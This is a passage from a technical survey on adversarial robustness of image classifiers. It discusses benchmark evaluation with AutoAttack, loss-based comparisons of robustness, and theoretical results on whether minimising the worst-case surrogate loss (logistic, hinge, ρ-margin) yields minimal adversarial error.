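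*VanillaBench* reports a robust accuracy of 75.28% for the most robust model, which is the same network with an added operation, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in its internal features. That figure comes from AutoAttack alone. An attack adapted to MeanSparse, which uses an approximate gradient for the added operation, lowers it to 73.10%. This puts the version with MeanSparse 0.6 points below the original network instead of 1.6 points above it. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, so the version with MeanSparse is second.

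AutoAttack's error can be larger than this. One entry built around a differential equation scores 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when the attacker also tries adversarial examples made for the network its developers based it on.

In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 74.97%, and a clean accuracy of 95.76% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used TRADES to train a vision transformer for 10,000 passes, mostly on synthetic images. RobustBench did not list this model in April 2026.

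RobustBench also excludes models that rely on randomness or an optimisation loop when they classify an image, because adapted attacks often break them and testing them properly takes more work (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*). Small changes in the test matter when models' scores are this close. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits FAB and uses a quarter of the test images, and its figures are about half a point higher than RobustBench's.

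The leaders are far from typical. The 98 models that VanillaBench examined in this category average 53.44% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy averages 12 points below that of the best model without adversarial training, and 7.6 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar design.

### Loss rises after stronger adversarial training

Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, compared trained networks by how much their loss rose under attack. They trained a 56-layer network against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255, then attacked every test image and averaged the largest loss increase they found for each.

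| Images | Attack radius | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.059 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.134 | 0.101 | 0.089 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1/255 | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 0.107 | 0.084 | 0.073 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 0.187 | 0.156 | 0.136 |

The average falls in every row as adversarial training becomes stronger. At a radius of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, it falls by a third. The standard deviations are larger than the averages (0.249 for the average of 0.134, for instance), so the rise varies greatly from image to image. But with 10,000 test images, the uncertainty in that average is only about 0.0025, and the differences between columns are too large to come from the choice of images. They could still partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

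Wen and colleagues interpret the fall as a smoothing effect, and robust accuracy did increase with stronger training. But they also found that stronger training made the networks less confident and moved their margins towards zero. Smaller logits can reduce a loss rise from 0.186 to 0.046 without changing any decision, as in the first table above. The experiment does not separate this effect from a real gain in robustness, so we cannot tell how much of the one-third reduction is due to each.

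Their results for clean images show that loss can improve while accuracy falls. On CIFAR-100, when they trained with one-step FGSM examples and doubled the training radius from 4/255 to 8/255, test accuracy fell from 62.0% to 59.8%, but test loss improved from 1.776 to 1.723. The network trained at the larger radius made more mistakes but with less confidence, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes most.

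### The Fashion-MNIST study

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, argues that models with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness. Durgule trained three copies of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, one on ordinary images and two with adversarial training at ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.2, and measured their robust accuracy on 10,000 test images using 20-step PGD with three random starts.

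| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule also recorded the loss after every step on 3,000 correctly classified images per network, using one random start. The two adversarially trained networks had similar curves, ending at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that average loss does not reliably distinguish levels of robustness.

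The comparison pairs losses from attacks at ε = 0.1 with accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, the two networks have similar losses and similar accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%). The result shows that loss at one perturbation budget does not predict accuracy at another. But robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 is no better a predictor, since a 2-point difference there becomes a 60-point difference at ε = 0.2.

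Durgule's general conclusion is still right, and it can be shown without an experiment. Every misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, so an average loss of 0.388 at the end of the attack means that at most 56% of the images are misclassified. It is also possible that none are, so accuracy on those images could be anywhere from 44% to 100%.

The study recommends looking instead at the step at which each image is first misclassified. It reports that failures were spread over many steps for the network trained at 0.1, while many images survived the whole attack on the network trained at 0.2. This contrast is hard to reconcile with the table. Dividing accuracy at ε = 0.1 by clean accuracy suggests that at least about 85% of correctly classified images should survive on the first network and 89% on the second. The share that survives every step is also the robust accuracy under a single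 start, so it is not an independent measure of robustness.

### What a fair comparison needs

The comparison requires attacking the networks with the same norm, radius, number of steps and number of starts, on the same images. If each network is tested only on images it classifies correctly, the two sets of images may differ in difficulty. Using several radii would have avoided the problem in the Fashion-MNIST study, because it would have given a loss and an accuracy at each radius.

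The comparison also needs a correction for scale. One option is to find the single multiplier of each network's logits that gives the lowest clean loss on a separate set of images, and then recompute every loss with that multiplier. The three versions of the network in the first table would then have identical losses. However, a single multiplier cannot correct for differences in confidence that vary from image to image. Scale also affects the attacker's search, so the attacker should try several scales or use a loss that does not depend on scale.

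Losses for individual images are more informative than their average. For example, three networks might each sort ten test images into two classes, all correctly before the attack.

| Network | Clean loss, every image | Rise in loss | Average rise | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.05 on nine images, 3.0 on one | 0.345 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.345 on every image | 0.345 | 0 |
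| C | 0.6 | 0.2 on every image | 0.2 | 10 |

A and B have the same average rise but different robust accuracies. C has the smallest average rise, but it misclassifies every image because its clean losses were already close to ln 2. Readers could see this if they had each image's clean and final losses. With more than two classes, the loss does not always determine the predicted class, so the evaluator should record that class too.

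Finally, the evaluator should run an attack that maximises the margin as well as one that maximises cross-entropy, because the classifier can be right on the input with the highest loss and still be wrong on another permitted input. The cross-entropy attack estimates the loss gap, and the two attacks together give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than either alone.

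## Whether minimising worst-case loss minimises worst-case error

Adversarial training lowers the highest loss in each ball to reduce the errors an adversary can cause. It can fail to reduce them even with unlimited data, an exact attack on every example and a model that can represent any function. For some data distributions, the worst-case cross-entropy approaches its minimum while an adversary can still make the classifier wrong on every input.

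Most of the theory covers two classes, where the sign of a score decides the class, as with the linear classifier. The margin m is the score for a positive example and the negated score for a negative one, and cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)). "Adversarial error" here means the adversarial risk defined earlier, and "adversarial logistic risk" means the average of the highest logistic loss in the ball around each example.

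### Consistency and calibration

A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers that drives the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the error to its minimum. Adversarial consistency is the same requirement for the worst-case surrogate risk and worst-case error. Calibration is the pointwise version. It requires that, at a single input x whose label is positive with probability η, nearly minimal expected loss implies nearly minimal expected error.

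*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) restates a classic result for the case without an adversary. A convex loss that is differentiable at m = 0 is consistent exactly when its slope there is negative. The logistic loss is consistent because its slope there is −1/2.

For example, suppose the probability of the positive class is η = 0.7. The expected logistic loss is lowest at a score of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, where it equals 0.611. It is 0.693 at a score of zero and higher still at negative scores. Any classifier whose expected loss is within 0.08 of the minimum must therefore predict the positive class, which is the better choice. If η = 0.5, the best score is zero, and a classifier with a score near zero may predict either class. Without an adversary, this doesn't increase the error, because either prediction is wrong half the time.

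With no adversary and no restriction on the classifier, calibration and consistency are equivalent, because the best score at each input does not depend on the scores at other inputs. With an adversary, the score at one input affects the worst-case loss of every example within ε of it. Calibration is still necessary for consistency, but it may not be sufficient.

### Two identical classes in one ball

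Meunier and colleagues found a distribution on which the logistic loss fails. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives a compact version. The two classes are equally common, and the inputs of both are uniformly distributed on the same ball of radius ε. An input therefore gives no information about its label, so every classifier has an error of at least 50%, and one that always predicts "positive" has an error of exactly 50%, even under attack.

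Now take a classifier fₙ whose score is 1/n everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where it is −1/n.

1. The centre is within ε of every input, so the adversary can move any positive example there. Its margin is then −1/n and its loss is ln(1 + e^(1/n)).
2. A negative example has a score of 1/n anywhere except the centre. The adversary leaves it in place, or moves it slightly if it is at the centre. Its margin is also −1/n, and its loss is the same.
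3. The classifier is therefore wrong on every attacked example, and its adversarial error is 100% for every n.
4. The adversarial logistic risk is ln(1 + e^(1/n)), which falls towards ln 2 as n grows.
5. No classifier has a lower risk than ln 2. An attack cannot reduce the risk, and without one, a score of s has an expected loss of ½ln(1 + e^(−s)) + ½ln(1 + e^s), which is lowest at s = 0, where it equals ln 2.

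The table compares fₙ with a classifier whose score is 1/n everywhere, including the centre.

| n | Adversarial logistic risk of fₙ | Adversarial error of fₙ | Adversarial logistic risk, constant score | Adversarial error, constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3133 | 100% | 0.8133 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.7444 | 100% | 0.6944 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.6982 | 100% | 0.6932 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.6936 | 100% | 0.6931 | 50% |

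The constant classifier always has the lower risk, but the difference in risk shrinks to zero while the errors stay 50 percentage points apart. A score of exactly zero everywhere reaches the minimum risk and has an error of only 50%. Minimising the risk exactly therefore avoids the worst possible error here, but a classifier can come arbitrarily close to the minimum risk and still have that error.

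A continuous score that dips smoothly from 1/n to −1/n near the centre fails in the same way as the score with an isolated point there, so the problem also arises for functions that a neural network can represent. The data are very unusual, however, because the classes are indistinguishable and the whole distribution fits inside one ball of radius ε.

### Which losses fail and which pass

Let φ(m) be the loss at margin m. If φ is convex, the average of φ(m) and φ(−m) is at least φ(0). So when an input is equally likely to have either label, a score of zero minimises the expected loss, and the risk of fₙ, which is φ(−1/n), approaches the minimum. The counterexample therefore applies to every convex loss. Meunier and colleagues prove that no convex loss of the margin is adversarially calibrated, and so none is adversarially consistent.

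Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found the exact condition. For a continuous, non-negative loss that never rises with the margin and falls to zero at large margins, the loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

the lowest value of ½φ(m) + ½φ(−m), over all m, is below φ(0)

Committing to one class must have a lower expected loss than a score of zero, even when both classes are equally likely.

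| Loss | Formula | φ(0) | Lowest average of φ(m) and φ(−m) | Adversarially consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Hinge | max(1 − m, 0) | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^m) | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 1/(1 + e^(m−τ)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
| ρ-margin | min(1, max(1 − m/ρ, 0)) | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

The sigmoid loss is not convex, but it still fails because its values at any margin and at the negative of that margin add up to 1. Shifting it to the right by any positive τ makes it pass. Meunier and colleagues showed that such shifted losses are calibrated and conjectured that they are consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed the conjecture.

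In the counterexample, the ρ-margin loss of fₙ is 1 for every attacked example. A constant score of ρ has a loss of 0 on positive examples and 1 on negative ones, so its risk is 0.5. The risk of fₙ therefore never approaches the minimum, and the counterexample fails for this loss. Frank and Niles-Weed also prove that the adversarial error exceeds its minimum by no more than the adversarial ρ-margin risk exceeds its own. If the risk is within 0.03 of its minimum, the error is within 3 percentage points of its minimum.

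These losses are harder to optimise. The ρ-margin loss is flat at all negative margins, so misclassified examples contribute no gradient. The shifted sigmoid has a slope everywhere, but it is almost flat when the margin is far below zero. Consistency compares minimum values and doesn't guarantee that training can reach them.

### When the logistic loss is good enough

A loss that fails on one strange distribution may still work on the distributions that matter. The simplest case is when some classifier has no adversarial error at all, for example because examples of different classes are always more than 2ε apart. Since every misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, as noted earlier,

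adversarial error ≤ adversarial logistic risk / ln 2

When the classes are far enough apart, the risk can approach zero, and the error must approach zero with it. The same holds for cross-entropy with any number of classes. In the uniform-ball example, the risk cannot fall below ln 2, so this inequality only limits the error to at most 100%, which fₙ reaches.

For classes that overlap or come closer together, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, for any distribution with a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary is adversarially consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is "unique up to degeneracy". An adversarial Bayes classifier is one with the lowest possible adversarial error, and it can be described by the set of inputs it classifies as positive. Two such sets, A₁ and A₂, are equivalent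 if every set that contains their intersection and lies inside their union also has the lowest possible adversarial error. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all such sets are equivalent.

Suppose negative examples lie between −2 and −1, positive ones lie between 1 and 2, and ε = 0.5. Thresholds at 0 and 0.3 both give zero adversarial error. No attacked example can land between them, so any classifier that labels everything above 0.3 positive and everything below 0 negative also gives zero adversarial error. The two threshold classifiers are therefore equivalent.

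In the uniform-ball example, "always positive" and "always negative" are both best, each with a worst-case error of 50%. The set that fₙ classifies as positive, everything except the centre, lies between their positive sets but gives a worst-case error of 100%. The two best classifiers are therefore not equivalent, and minimising the worst-case logistic loss does not guarantee the lowest worst-case error.

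Frank works out two examples with Gaussian classes in one dimension. If both classes have a mean of zero but different variances, the best classifier is unique and the logistic loss is consistent for every ε. If the variances are equal and the means differ, the best classifier is unique only when ε is less than half the distance between the means. For example, with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold at zero has an adversarial error of 30.9% at ε = 0.5, lower than the 50% of a constant answer. At ε = 1.2 the threshold's error is 57.9%, so the two constant answers are tied for best, and because they are not equivalent, the best classifier is not unique.

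In this example, the logistic loss fails only when ε is so large that the best defence is to ignore the input. That supports the view that such failures are unusual, but Frank cites a distribution for which the best ordinary classifier is unique and the best adversarial classifier is not, at any ε above zero. General conditions for uniqueness remain an open problem, and the available method for finding all the best classifiers works only in one dimension. The density requirement also strictly excludes images, because their stored colour values are whole numbers, though the result for well-separated classes does not need a density.

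Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, suggest that the lack of a principled surrogate may explain why robust accuracy is so much lower than ordinary accuracy. This explanation seems doubtful for photographs. If images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, as the defenders of certification assume, a sufficiently low worst-case cross-entropy would guarantee high robust accuracy. The problem would then be that training does not achieve such a low loss on new images.

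### How fast the error falls

Consistency describes only the limit, whereas real training stops above the minimum. A classifier's excess risk and excess error are the amounts by which its risk and error exceed their lowest possible values.

Even without an adversary, the logistic loss limits excess error only in proportion to the square root of the excess risk. An excess risk of 0.005 limits the excess error to about 10 percentage points, and limiting it to 1 point requires an excess risk a hundred times smaller.

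Frank's 2025 paper gives the first bounds of this kind for the risks that adversarial training usually minimises. The bounds depend on how ambiguous the inputs are after the best possible attack. Under Massart's noise condition, applied to the attacked data, every attacked input still belongs to one class with probability at least ½ + α. The excess adversarial error is then at most a constant times the excess adversarial risk. The constants below follow from Frank's formula for the logistic loss.

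| Probability of the likelier class at every attacked input | Excess adversarial error is at most |
|---|---|
| at least 75% | 20 × the excess risk |
| at least 60% | 130 × the excess risk |
| at least 51% | 13,000 × the excess risk |

In Frank's example of the first row, inputs are spread evenly over two intervals at least 2ε apart. Labels are positive with probability 1/4 on the left and 3/4 on the right. The adversary cannot mix the two intervals, so the best attack leaves these probabilities unchanged. An excess logistic risk of 0.0005 then guarantees an adversarial error within 1 percentage point of the minimum. Usually, the attack changes the probabilities. The original data can satisfy Massart's condition even when the best adversarial classifier is not unique. Nobody has found general conditions on the original data that guarantee the condition for the attacked data.

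The two Gaussian classes with equal variances never satisfy the condition, because some attacked inputs always have class probabilities arbitrarily close to 50%. The best attack moves each class by ε towards the other. If the classes have a standard deviation of 1 and means 1 apart, the share of attacked inputs with class probabilities between 49% and 51% is about 4% at ε = 0.1, 16% at ε = 0.4 and 95% at ε = 0.49. At ε = 0.5 the two attacked classes coincide and consistency fails.

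Frank's third bound covers such cases whenever the best classifier is unique. It implies that the error converges, but it is far too loose to use. For these Gaussians at ε = 0.1, it keeps the excess error below 100% only when the excess logistic risk is below about one ten-millionth. Frank says that one of the constants seems to be an artefact of the proof, and whether the bounds can be improved remains open.

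### Why three groups disagreed

Between 2020 and 2022, three groups published seemingly contradictory results about adversarial surrogates. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) published the first paper, *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, and later rewrote it completely as a corrigendum. Most of the remaining differences come from which functions the classifier may use and whether a score of exactly zero counts as an error.

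| Work | Functions allowed | A score of zero under attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | linear, with weights of length 1 | wrong for both labels | no convex loss is calibrated, but some non-convex ones are |
| Awasthi and colleagues | linear models, related models and small ReLU networks | wrong for both labels | no continuous loss of the margin is consistent for linear models |
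| Meunier and colleagues | all measurable functions | counts as "positive" | no convex loss is calibrated or consistent |
| Frank and Niles-Weed | all measurable functions | counts as "negative" | some continuous, non-convex losses are consistent |

Bao and colleagues originally stated that calibration always implies consistency, which would make their calibrated losses consistent too. Awasthi and colleagues disproved the general claim, and the corrigendum withdraws it. The corrigendum also corrects the definition of calibration, with only minor changes to the main results.

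In an experiment by Awasthi and colleagues, minimising the worst-case surrogate loss does not minimise the worst-case error. Inputs are uniform on a circle of radius 1, and ε is 0.707. All labels on the right half are positive, those in the lower left quarter are negative, and those in the upper left quarter are negative with probability 3/4. The best linear classifier points at 45 degrees and has an adversarial error of 50.0%. Minimising the hinge, ramp, sigmoid or logistic loss gives a direction of only about 7 or 8 degrees and an adversarial error of about 52.6%. The ramp and sigmoid losses are calibrated here and the other two are not, but this makes almost no difference. A linear classifier cannot choose its score at each input separately, so it has to trade some inputs off against others, and the trade-off that minimises a surrogate loss is different from the one that minimises the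 error.

Awasthi and colleagues state in their abstract that, without assumptions on the data, no continuous surrogate is consistent in the adversarial setting. Frank and Niles-Weed find that the ρ-margin loss, which is continuous, is consistent. This contradicts the abstract's wording but not the theorem behind it, because the theorem concerns linear classifiers with weights of length 1, whereas Frank and Niles-Weed allow every measurable function.

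The failure of the logistic loss can also depend on fixing the length of the weights. In a second experiment, the positive and negative examples lie on two parallel line segments, and a linear classifier exists with no adversarial error at ε = 0.1. With the length of the weights fixed, minimising the four common losses still gave adversarial errors of 7.0% to 7.8%. If the weights could grow, scaling up those of the error-free classifier would bring its adversarial logistic risk as close to zero as one likes, so minimising that risk would also bring the adversarial error close to zero.

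Meunier and colleagues object to the other convention, which counts a score of zero as wrong for both labels. Suppose there is a single input and its label is a coin flip. A score of zero minimises every convex loss, but its error under this convention is 100%, while any other score has an error of 50%. No convex loss would then be consistent even without an adversary, which contradicts the classic result. We may therefore learn nothing about adversaries from an impossibility proof that uses this convention.

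The main negative results do not depend on this convention, however. The scores of fₙ are never zero, so the uniform-ball example works under either convention. For the linear models of Bao and colleagues, a score between −ε and ε means that the decision boundary passes through the ball, so an adversary can make the prediction wrong whichever label is true. Convex losses favour such small scores when the two labels are almost equally likely, which leaves the classifier open to attack.

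### Bounds for the models that people train

Ordinary consistency is defined over all measurable functions, but training is restricted to a limited set H, such as networks with a given architecture. An H-consistency bound limits how far a model's error exceeds the lowest error in H, given how far its surrogate risk exceeds the lowest surrogate risk in H. Unlike consistency, it applies to a model that has only approximately minimised the surrogate risk.

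Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, derives such bounds for many losses. The adversarial results follow the same pattern as before. A useful bound exists for the highest value of the ρ-margin loss in the ball, but under mild assumptions on H, none exists for the highest value of a convex loss or the sigmoid loss.

*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) offers an alternative that is easier to optimise. It constructs smooth adversarial versions of comp-sum losses, a family that includes cross-entropy and the mean absolute error, and these versions have H-consistency bounds. Zhong reports that networks trained with them had higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under AutoAttack than TRADES networks in every setting tested. This suggests that the theory can lead to better training methods, but it does not establish that consistency caused the improvement, because a new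 loss also changes how training proceeds.

The bounds also include terms called minimisability gaps. For a given loss, the gap is the difference between the lowest average loss that one model in H can reach and the average loss if the best model in H were chosen separately for each input. The gap depends on H and the data, so further training cannot reduce it. When it is large, a surrogate risk close to its minimum guarantees little about the error.

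### How low the worst-case cross-entropy can go

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) shows how to calculate the lowest adversarial cross-entropy that any classifier can have on a finite set of examples, with any number of classes. Comparing a model's adversarial cross-entropy with this minimum shows how close the model is to it.

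Let ψ be the lowest probability that a classifier assigns to an example's true class anywhere in that example's ball. If the balls of several examples, each from a different class, share a point, the class probabilities at that point sum to at most 1, so the examples' values of ψ must too. The lowest possible risk is the smallest average of −ln ψ that satisfies all these constraints. Finding it is a convex problem with linear constraints, so standard software can solve it without attacking any network.

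Earlier work did this for a version of the 0-1 loss that equals 1 − ψ. Since 1 − ψ never exceeds −ln ψ, the result is also a lower bound for cross-entropy, but a weaker one.

| Examples whose balls overlap | Lowest adversarial cross-entropy | Bound from the 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| One cat and one dog | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| One cat, overlapping with each of two dogs | 0.637 | 0.333 |
| A cat, a dog and a fox, all sharing a point | 1.099 | 0.667 |

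In the second row, the best cross-entropy comes from guaranteeing 1/3 to the cat and 2/3 to each dog. A classifier that does so answers "dog" where the balls overlap. An adversary can make it misclassify the cat but not the dogs, and no classifier has a lower adversarial error.

García Trillos and García Trillos also tried the method on three classes of 20 points each in the plane. As ε grew, the lower bound for cross-entropy rose to ln 3 (1.099), the loss of a classifier that gives every class a probability of 1/3. By then, the adversary could completely confuse the three classes. If no two examples from different classes are within 2ε of each other, the bound is zero and gives no information. The bound also applies only to the examples in the calculation, and a larger sample can contain more conflicts.

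The first row of the table shows that the uniform-ball failure can occur with only two examples. Suppose a cat and a dog are 1.5ε apart. The lowest risk is ln 2, and the best possible adversarial error is 50%, because the two balls overlap and a classifier can be robust on only one of the animals. But a classifier's risk can be arbitrarily close to ln 2 even though an adversary can make it wrong about both. This happens when it gives "cat" a probability just above 1/2 everywhere except at one point in both balls, where the probability is just below 1/2.
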